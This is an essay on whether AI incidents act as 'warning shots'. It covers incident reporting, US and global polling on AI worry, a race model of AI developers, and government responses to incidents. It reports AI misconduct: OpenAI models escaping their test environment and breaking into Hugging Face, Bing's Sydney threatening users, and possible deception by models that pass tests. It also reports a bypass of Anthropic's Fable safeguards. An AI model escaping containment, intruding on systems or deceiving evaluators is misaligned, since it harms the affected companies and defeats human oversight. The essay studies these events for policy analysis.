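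Congress first told federal officials to investigate crashes in 1926, when few Americans had ever flown. It created the forerunner of today's FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Public alarm may therefore matter most before a technology has a strong regulator, because a regulator can act on later accidents even when the public isn't alarmed. If so, it matters whether governments set up a strong regulator for AI before or after people get used to the technology.

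### Noticing an AI incident and finding its cause

There is no general duty to report AI incidents, as there is for aircraft accidents, though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to report incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), organizations define, classify, monitor and report AI incidents inconsistently, which makes it hard to compare incidents or learn from them.

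The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports. So if journalists stop covering a type of failure because readers have heard about it before, the database could show fewer of those failures even if the real number is rising.

Raw counts can also exaggerate the danger. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that incident reports are likely to persuade people that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is only becoming more common. If people use AI ten times as much and each use is half as likely to go wrong, incidents will still rise fivefold. Such counts could make people more afraid of AI as it spreads.

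In 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, published criteria for a successful warning shot. The event must be likely to happen and come early enough for governments to act. It must be striking, sudden and unexpected. People must believe that AI caused it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a policy ready. MIRI thinks it quite plausible that no event will meet all these conditions. But its standard for success is a response that prevents human extinction, and a law could fall far short of that and still count as corrective policy.

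MIRI worries that when change is gradual, people may get used to each small step, which it calls "frog boiling". Drones delivered tear gas in 2018 and 2024, causing regional outrage but no lasting response. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only unmanned vehicles, and MIRI notes that the press treats such assaults as defence-industry news. Habit is only one possible explanation, since many people outside Ukraine want it to win and are glad that machines are replacing soldiers.

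A disruption to everyday life seems to get more attention than a technically serious attack. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They did no physical damage, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. Within three weeks federal officials had ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. People noticed this incident more because it disrupted a familiar service they depended on.

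Even when everyone notices the harm, investigators may be unable to show that AI caused it. MIRI gives the example of a pandemic. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. An AI company could search its records for the relevant conversations, but it might not have kept them, or might prefer to hide them. The attacker could also have spread the work over several accounts and models, or used a model that no company monitors. Cyberattacks can be easier to trace. When attackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which their code changed showed that AI agents were writing it.

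In Elmore's hospital scenario, nobody connects the deaths because each hospital finds its own explanation. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that EU rules for financial companies already combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Similar rules for hospitals might have revealed the pattern. But the paper found no earlier work that used real incidents to test criteria for escalating AI incidents to a higher authority.

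Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. After a car or plane crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to a faulty product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still argue about whether social media algorithms cause the harms people blame on them, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media. Time can also make it easier to assign responsibility. In the early decades of the car, people did not think manufacturers were responsible for safety, and that expectation took many years to develop.

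### Reading an incident as a sign of worse

Gwern argues that an incident becomes a warning shot only when people conclude that it is one. Gwern's example is Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. People could have taken the threats as evidence that developers did not control their systems. But Sydney had no way to carry them out, so many people found them funny and turned them into memes, while Microsoft patched the chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the episode as an obvious failure that testers missed in a low-stakes application. Gwern expects early AI attempts at deception to look just as clumsy and harmless, because the systems making them will be too weak to succeed.

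Familiarity can reduce how much an incident changes people's beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is on course to cause a catastrophe, and then an AI system deceives its operators. They think there was a 90% chance of this happening if AI is that dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't, so the incident should raise their estimate from 20% to about 69%. Now suppose they have heard so many similar stories that they think there was a 60% chance of this happening even if AI is safe. The same incident should then raise their estimate from 20% to only about 27%.

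The smaller change is reasonable if the earlier stories showed that harmless systems often behave this way, but less so if those systems were harmless only because they were weak. A deception that failed in 2023 is weak evidence of what would happen if a far more capable system tried the same thing, just as years without an accident at reactors of an old design are weak evidence that a new design is safe.

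Elmore agrees that an event has to contradict people's expectations, and gives ChatGPT as a successful example. It surprised many people who had felt sure that computers could not hold a conversation. Elmore already had views about what this ability would imply for the speed of AI progress, and within months had left a job in another field and founded the campaign group PauseAI US. Someone without those views might have been just as surprised and done nothing. Elmore concludes that campaigners should teach people a general way of thinking about AI risk before a disaster happens, because they can't predict what form it will take.

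### Having a proposal ready

A review of past disasters, written with AI governance in mind, found that international agreements tended to follow when five conditions already held: an institution with technical expertise existed, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, governments' interests aligned, and a solution was available. The Chernobyl treaties fit this pattern.

The ozone treaty is an even better example. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for ten years. By the time researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme already had a framework for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont was developing profitable substitutes and came to support regulation. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol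 in 1987. People had used spray cans and refrigerators for decades, but the treaty did not require them to give these up because substitutes for CFCs were available.

COVID-19 met fewer of the conditions. Governments disputed its origin and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to agree on a pandemic treaty, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States and with no power of enforcement. AI has no international body with the technical expertise and diplomatic standing that the nuclear agency had in 1986. But the review covers only a few famous cases, and its conditions overlap, so it is more useful for suggesting what matters than for predicting what will happen.

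In 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that if governments would not restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous after a pandemic had killed millions, they would be very unlikely to restrict AI after a smaller disaster. Little money depends on the virus research, whereas huge sums depend on AI. Soares had advised people worried about AI to treat biological risk as a practice run. The Biden administration did propose $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but Congress dropped it from the bill.

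Critics replied that the pandemic was only one case. Governments spent heavily to prevent the millennium computer bug before it had done any harm. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle its nuclear weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress took ten weeks to put airport security under a new federal agency, although flying was already familiar. Policy on virus research has also changed since Soares wrote. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials had written new rules. The order came five years after the pandemic began and covers only federally funded work, so it only partly supports the critics.

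An incident can also strengthen the case for more AI, which is why MIRI includes backlash in its criteria. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of an attack, it argued that the abilities they had used were also essential for defence. A government hit by an AI-designed virus would probably want AI to help develop a vaccine, and one that lost a battle to AI-controlled drones would want drones of its own. Familiarity makes this response easier, because people who use AI every day will readily think of it as part of the solution.

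### Why a disaster might not stop a race

Even if everyone is alarmed and a rule is ready, competition may prevent its enactment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, models two developers racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. One leads and the other follows. Their payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The leader's payoff minus the follower's is (1 − 2S)πV − I, where V is the value of a working system, π is the probability that it is safe, S is the follower's share of that value, and I is the cost of deployment. Each developer's loss from a disaster, D, cancels out, so the advantage of going first is the same however bad the disaster would be.

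Suppose the prize is worth 100, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, and the follower gets nothing. A frightening incident then makes both developers double their estimate of the loss from a disaster.

| | Disaster costs each 1,000 | Disaster costs each 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −130 | −330 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −200 | −400 |
| Advantage of going first | 70 | 70 |

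Both developers expect to lose heavily, but each still does better by going first. The incident can even strengthen the incentive to race. If one developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it expects going first to reduce the chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 100 if the estimated cost of a disaster is 1,000, and 200 if the estimate doubles.

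The winner-takes-all prize gives the developers a reason to race. The loss from a disaster drops out of their decision because the model assumes that if one developer holds back, the other will deploy anyway, with the same risk. Suppose instead that each thinks its own restraint might lead the rival to hold back too, in which case neither gains nor loses anything. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, restraint is the better choice when the chance of this is above 35%. If the loss would be 2,000, the threshold falls to 17.5%. Under this assumption, a frightening incident that doubles the developers' estimate of the loss halves the trust they need in order to stop.

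Tan discusses a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) that reaches a similar result. In their model, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, when each side can still decide whether to cooperate. Once a race is under way, Tan argues, a developer has to assume its rival will keep going. So the dispute is largely about whether rivals can observe and trust each other's restraint, and an incident might change that by leading them to negotiate.

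Tan also shows how liability could restore the effect of the risk. The regulator would require a deposit from each developer before deployment and keep it if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader bears this cost, so it doesn't cancel out. In Tan's equations, the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, and a deposit of 350 would remove the advantage of going first in the example above. If the developer lost the deposit for any uncertified deployment, as Tan's description implies, 70 would be enough. Making developers take full account of the harm to both sides would require a deposit of 2,000, twice what a disaster costs each of them. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still discourage unsafe deployment.

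Sharing the prize would also work, though in this example the follower would need almost 49% of it. A rule that stopped both developers from deploying an unsafe system would be simpler. Each would then get zero instead of −130, so each should favour the rule if it also binds the other. The rule would be hard to enforce, because a developer that sees its rival close to success has a strong reason to break it first.

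Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the assumption that both sides suffer equally from a failure. They argue that most AI accidents will mainly harm the places where people deploy the system, as accidents at nuclear power plants do. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and regulators ended this by making the companies pay for the harm they caused. Waymo, a cautious company, has outlasted Uber's and Cruise's driverless-car projects. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Tan's model would describe only the most extreme disasters, and an ordinary AI accident would give the company responsible a good reason to slow down.

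### Replies to the pessimists

Politicians may not act before a large AI disaster, even though AI could kill them too. Some people who fear AI catastrophe think this personal danger will make politicians act in time, and they compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments quickly understood. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on terms, and by the 1980s they had tens of thousands of warheads. Personal danger also does not guarantee good policy. COVID-19 put Boris Johnson in intensive care and Donald Trump in hospital while each was leading a government. And some politicians may not believe that AI could kill them until they see a serious incident.

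A second reply is that people can prepare for incidents. Campaigners can draft laws, build support among legislators and explain beforehand what a given kind of incident would mean. Congress had argued over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years before the Exxon Valdez, so it had proposals to work from when the public became angry. Governments could also decide now which events would trigger an investigation or a pause, before companies and voters have a particular incident to argue about. This is compatible with Elmore's doubts, which are about people who wait for a disaster instead of persuading others themselves. But people who have prepared for a warning shot may be tempted to see one in every ambiguous event, and lose credibility by the time a serious one comes.

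Accidents can also be useful without creating political will. By studying a real failure, engineers learn details they could not have predicted. Aviation investigators use crashes in this way, although everyone already wants planes to be safe. This works only if the failure is small enough to survive and someone is required to investigate it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the broadest case against the pessimists. They describe AI as a "normal technology" that, like electricity or the internet, will change society greatly but over decades. Factory owners took almost forty years to get large productivity gains from electric power, because they had to redesign their buildings and their work around it. If AI spreads through the most consequential kinds of work at a similar pace, people will discover most of its faults where little is at stake, and companies and regulators will have time to correct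 them. Getting used to AI would then mostly mean learning what it does well and badly. Regulators can also act without a general fear of computers. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in May 2010, American regulators introduced new limits on trading within five weeks.

This argument depends on adoption being slow and on faults appearing early. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and the military has adopted AI quickly for dangerous work. MIRI estimates that 80,000 American personnel use the Maven targeting system, and reports that sceptical operators' doubts fade as they use AI. Gradual correction would also miss an AI system that behaved well in tests and badly once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it, partly with the help of AI. They also accept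 that regulation is already too slow for the technology, so they recommend early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would give investigators of AI incidents some of what aviation accident investigators have long had.

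## Public worry about AI as use has spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to discover AI's faults gradually, by using it. If people also grew calmer, polls should show worry falling as use spread. In the United States, use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than doubled since 2023, but worry about AI has not fallen.

### Use and worry in the same polls

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The latest figures come from Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and are based on Pew's survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026 (SSRS, 2026). The figures for ChatGPT come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

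| Year | Have used ChatGPT (%) | More concerned than excited (%) | More excited than concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not yet released | 37 | 18 |
| 2022 | no figure | 38 | 15 |
| 2023 | 18 | 52 | 10 |
| 2024 | 23 | 51 | 11 |
| 2025 | 34 | 50 | 10 |
| 2026 | 44 | 52 | 9 |

(Pew reworded the ChatGPT question in 2026, so the last rise in use may be partly an artefact.)

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023. Fewer than one adult in five had used ChatGPT by then, so most of the newly concerned were probably reacting to what they had heard about AI rather than to their own experience. Laurin found that people become more favorable to a policy or a president within days of its arrival, but concern about AI rose when ChatGPT arrived. Prominent AI researchers also publicly warned of human extinction in 2023, which may have added to the concern.

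In Pew's polls, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026. The question doesn't measure how strong the concern is, so someone who went from mildly uneasy to terrified would give the same answer. AI systems also became far more capable over that period. If the danger grew too, steady worry could mean that people were getting used to a rising risk, but polls can't show how large the risk was.

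Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. But five other pollsters have repeated at least some of their questions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) presents results from a regular survey with Bentley University. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults in March 2026. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on about 1,100 people in each wave. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of about 1,300 people each, with 1,241 people answering both. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* is based on an online survey of 5,154 adults that used quotas instead of random sampling.

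| Pollster | Use or familiarity | Worry |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Call themselves knowledgeable about AI: 64% in 2024, 70% in 2026 | AI does more harm than good: 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| Quinnipiac University | Have used AI for research: 37% in April 2025, 51% in March 2026 | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives: 44%, then 55% |
| NORC | Use AI in personal life: 58% in August 2025, 62% in November 2025 | AI will make society worse over 20 years: 51%, then 54% |
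| Annenberg | Used AI many times or almost daily in the past month: 38% in February and March 2026, 34% in June and July | AI's effect on the country over ten years will be negative: 42%, then 39% |
| Rutgers | Have used a major AI tool: 50% in late 2024, 72% in summer 2026 | Angry about AI: 19%, then 30% |

Gallup's figures come closest to what the argument predicts. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points in two years, then rose by eight points the next year, while more people than before called themselves knowledgeable about AI. Among adults under 30, the share began rising earlier, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

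The 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's poll seems to have come mainly from people who previously had no opinion. Their share fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points. Many people seem to have formed a negative view as they heard more, much as Australians did on paid surrogacy.

The changes in the NORC and Annenberg surveys were small enough to be sampling error. AI use can also fall, as it did in the Annenberg survey, where the share of respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between the two waves.

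More use did not always make people feel better informed. In Quinnipiac University's trend tables (2026), the share who said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026.

### Users and non-users

People who use AI a lot are more optimistic about it than people who don't. Annenberg's second survey wave, from 16 June to 19 July 2026, compared 253 people who had not used AI in the past month with 583 light users and 483 heavy users. The table gives the percentage in each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

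| Effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country overall | 54 | 40 | 29 |
| Education | 49 | 42 | 31 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 63 | 55 |
| Accuracy of online news | 57 | 50 | 49 |
| Jobs | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| Privacy | 68 | 69 | 69 |

Heavy users are much more hopeful about education, where they may have seen the benefits themselves. They are as worried as everyone else about jobs and privacy. A person can use a chatbot every day without learning anything about whether employers will cut staff or what companies do with the data. Daily use probably doesn't teach people much about a rare catastrophe either.

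NORC found a similar gap in trust. In November 2025, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of people who never used it. NORC concludes that familiarity appears to build confidence. But, as with driverless taxis, the users may have trusted AI more to begin with. If use had no effect on trust, people who trusted AI would have to have been about four times as likely as the rest to become daily users. That is easy to believe, since few people would consult a source every day if they doubted its answers. Education may also explain part of the gap, because graduates in NORC's sample both used AI more and trusted it more.

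Annenberg's two survey waves show a hint of this sorting. Among non-users, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country rose from 46% to 54% in four months. It fell from 47% to 40% among light users and from 34% to 29% among heavy users, while the share in the whole sample hardly moved. This is the pattern we would expect if some worried people had stopped using AI and become non-users. The groups are small enough that chance could explain part of it.

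National trends can't settle whether using AI reassures people, because the expected effect is small. Pew found that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026. If taking up AI lowered the chance of being worried by the full 25 points that separate Annenberg's non-users from its heavy users, that rise would have cut the share who were worried by about four points. The true figure would probably be lower, because most new users are not heavy users. Pew's measure of concern rose by one point over those two years. Either use reassures people much less than the gap suggests, or bad news about AI worried them about as much as use reassured them.

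The gap between daily users and other adults also depends on the question. In the Rutgers survey, half of all adults and 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about AI. Daily users made up 27% of adults, so about 51% of everyone else was worried, a difference of only three points. People can evidently expect AI to benefit the country and still worry about it.

In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily AI users said they knew the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users scored about the same as the whole sample, getting 49% right compared with 48%. Overconfidence like this could lead people to accept AI's risks as normal, though so far it has not made daily users much less worried.

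Knowing more about AI, or believing that one does, seems to strengthen both concern and excitement about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But 44% of the first group were also excited about it, compared with 12% of the second.

Before chatbots were common, Horowitz and colleagues had found that familiarity could make people either more or less supportive of AI. In their 2018 and 2020 surveys, people familiar with AI were more supportive of most of the autonomous systems they were asked about, but not of autonomous weapons. People were also warier of handing over tasks they already did themselves, such as driving. Chatbots can now do some of the work that office workers and students do themselves, which may be why young adults, who use AI more than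 older people, are more pessimistic about it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

### Which worries grew

Worry about jobs has grown most consistently. According to TechSpot (2026), 71% of Americans told Pew in June 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. Gallup's figure for the next ten years rose from 73% to 79% in a year, and Quinnipiac's rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months. But YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, when 63% expected fewer jobs. Far fewer people worry about their own jobs. In March 2026, 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were concerned AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21%.

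Misinformation and privacy worry even more people, but most of the available figures were measured only once. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% of respondents were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

Fear of extinction is harder to measure because answers depend heavily on wording. Quinnipiac published another poll on 30 September 2026, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is 32 points more than in the YouGov survey, which asked about any technology. Two weeks before Quinnipiac's poll, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. A question that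 names human survival may also suggest the idea to people who had not been thinking about it.

Concern that AI will end humanity has also grown, though not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this concern in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in September 2026.

Differences in AI use can't explain why the two parties diverged, since 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were heavy users in Annenberg's second wave. Rutgers also found the parties diverging on trust. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure stayed at 46%. People seem to take their view of AI partly from their party, as the cultural cognition experiment on nanotechnology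 would predict. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and Democrats may be reacting against that.

When asked to choose, more people still fear humans misusing AI than AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), asked about each goal separately. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

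### Before and after 21 July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the Hugging Face break-in. If the incident alarmed the public, worry should have been higher in the following weeks than just before. Annenberg finished the second wave of its survey on 19 July, so that wave is a good baseline, but measuring any change would take a third wave with the same questions. Rutgers interviewed people from 5 July to 1 August and reported all their answers together, so its results mix views from before and after the disclosure.

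Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the date. In March, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. The results show no sign of lasting alarm, though the question is a poor measure of it, since a break-in at a software company may not change what people expect from AI in their own lives. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would have been more useful, but the March poll did not include it.

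Different pollsters have also asked whether AI is developing too fast. Pew found that 63% thought so in February, YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, and the Associated Press and NORC found 64% in October. Pew let people say they were unsure, and 16% did, which partly explains why its figure is lower than YouGov's. These figures are not evidence that the July disclosure changed opinion on this question.

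Worry seems to have risen in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. By then, industry figures had issued a series of public warnings about AI, and the rise came sooner after those warnings than after the July break-in. Kasperson and colleagues would count these industry figures as amplification stations, and much of the public may have heard of the break-in only through them.

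The lack of a visible reaction in the polls is weak evidence that people had become used to AI, because most were already worried before July, which left less room for worry to rise. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Visschers and Siegrist found that people in Switzerland who distrusted nuclear operators before Fukushima saw more risk afterwards, which suggests that Americans would not be easy to reassure after a worse AI incident.

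### Outside the United States

Pew surveyed people in 37 countries for *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, by Lippert and colleagues (2026). Awareness of AI had grown, as had concern in some places. Concern was especially widespread in high-income countries, where people have generally had more access to AI, which is the opposite of what one would expect if familiarity calmed people. But rich countries differ in many other ways, including how many office jobs AI might replace, so this comparison is as weak as the one between France and countries without nuclear power.

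Britons, like Americans, have taken up AI without becoming comfortable with it. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over in April 2026 and found that 48% would rather avoid AI, 41% were afraid of it and 24% thought it was positive for humanity, although 43% expected to use it. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that about half of Britons use it every week. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry rose in September 2026, after warnings like those Americans were hearing.

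### Worry and priority

People can worry about an issue without thinking of it when they vote. Political scientists call the importance people give an issue its salience. Someone who tells Pew that they are more concerned than excited about AI may still vote on prices or health care, because the answer doesn't measure salience.

Worry about AI may matter little in politics until an incident happens, and then matter a great deal. In a discussion published by the magazine The Argument, one participant suggested that a crisis would change the issue's salience. Another, Lakshya Jain, compared AI with abortion. Polls had found that overturning Roe v. Wade would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections became clear only after the Supreme Court did it.

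Support for rules does not seem to depend on fear of catastrophe. The consultancy Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, found that people supported six proposed AI policies, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals, but not conservatives, to worry about such risks. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But people can tell a pollster they support a rule without caring much about it, and legislators have little to fear from voters who support a rule but vote on other issues. Voters who do care have no obvious party to reward, since few Americans in the October poll thought either major party was better at handling AI.

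Data centres have drawn much stronger feelings. Between Annenberg's two waves, opposition to building new ones locally rose from 49% to 61%, the largest change in the survey, while the same respondents' views of AI's effect on the country barely moved. Heavy users (60%) were nearly as opposed as non-users (64%). When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons in March, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. By October, data centres had become an issue in major election campaigns. So AI has gained political weight through its effects on household bills and neighbourhoods, and a politician can respond by blocking a data centre, which does nothing to make models running elsewhere safer.

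## What governments and companies did after AI incidents, 2023 to 2026

Governments have also responded to incidents involving AI systems themselves, sometimes within weeks. On 21 January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the presidential primary two days later. Eighteen days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with artificial voices also covered AI-generated voices. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

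The table compares this case with seven others and counts the time from when the public learned of each incident.

| Incident | Harm | Familiar kind of harm? | Main response | Binding? | Time to binding measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nude images of school pupils, autumn 2023 | Sexual humiliation | Yes | Take It Down Act (federal) | Yes | 18 months |
| Biden robocall, January 2024 | Attempt to stop people voting | Yes | FCC ruling | Yes | 18 days |
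| Suicide of a boy attached to a chatbot, public in October 2024 | Death | Partly | California law on companion chatbots | Yes | 12 months |
| Antisemitic posts by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, July 2025 | Hate speech | Yes | Apology, and a court order in Turkey | Only in Turkey | 1 day |
| Spying campaign run mostly by AI, November 2025 | Theft of data | Partly | Hearing in Congress | No | None in almost 13 months |
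| Sexualized images of real people by Grok, from December 2025 | Sexual humiliation | Yes | Bans in Indonesia and Malaysia, new offence in force in Britain | Yes, though the bans were temporary | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable model, June 2026 | None known | No | US export controls | Yes, for 18 days | Probably days |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Intrusion at Hugging Face and four other services | No | Company pauses, bills, subpoenas | No | None in 4½ months |

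### Familiar harms and new ones

New statutes took a year or more. In autumn 2023, students in New Jersey and Texas discovered that classmates had used AI apps to make fake nude pictures of them. Senators introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. It made publishing such images a crime and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. California passed a law on companion chatbots after the parents of two teenagers who had taken their own lives sued chatbot companies. The law requires companies that run these chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the day he signed that law, saying it might lead to a complete ban on minors using the products.

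The quick measures came from officials who already had the power to act. The FCC acted under a 1991 law. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, about two weeks after users began asking it to undress people in photographs, and lifted the blocks within weeks, when xAI promised new safeguards. In 2025 the British Parliament had outlawed making such images, and ministers brought the offence into force in early February 2026.

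On this evidence, familiarity with a harm speeds up lawmaking, because legislators have often dealt with something similar and already have definitions, precedents and an agency in charge. The argument about normalization concerns familiarity with the technology, which is different. Voters in New Hampshire, for example, knew about fraudulent phone calls long before anyone could clone a president's voice. Familiarity with a harm does not always lead to a law, though. American law protects most hate speech, so Grok's antisemitic posts led to no rule in the United States. Less than a week after the posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

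Loss-of-control incidents have not yet led to a law, but it is too early to compare them with deepfakes. Four and a half months after the New Jersey deepfake case became public, nobody had introduced the Take It Down Act, whereas members of Congress introduced a bill on loss of control two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. If a loss-of-control bill becomes law before 2028, it will have matched the speed of the deepfake law.

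A larger set of cases suggests another reason for the difference: it is easier to legislate against anonymous people who make deepfakes than against rich companies with lobbyists. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Those with no known developer or operator, mostly deepfakes, prompted the strongest demands for legislation. Meta and Google supported one such law, the Take It Down Act. Many incidents in which one large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had a formal response on record. The database depends on press coverage, so these proportions may not hold for AI incidents in general.

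### What moved Washington before July

The strongest federal action on AI in 2026 came before any comparable accident. The Trump administration took office intending to remove AI regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software. Mythos alarmed national security officials and financial regulators, who feared attacks on banks, according to *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). In early June Trump issued an executive order that set up a classified process for testing what models could do in cyberattacks. The order invited companies to give the government access to their models 30 days before release, but ruled out using this to create a mandatory licence.

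Later that week the government imposed something close to licensing. After Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. At the government's request, OpenAI also delayed the wide release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol until 9 July.

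Officials acted on a demonstration of what a model could do and on a weakness that an outside company had found. This fits the idea that people react strongly to what is new, but the Commerce Department also had an export law it could already use. That law would have done little about the danger that appeared in July during a developer's own tests, because export controls restrict who may use a model.

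### The Hugging Face break-in as a political event

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets, and it found no sign of changes to the public models on its site.

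Some members of Congress reacted at once. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the break-in as a reason for it. However, Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. Lieu and Moran already had a solution and used the break-in to argue for it, much as Kingdon described.

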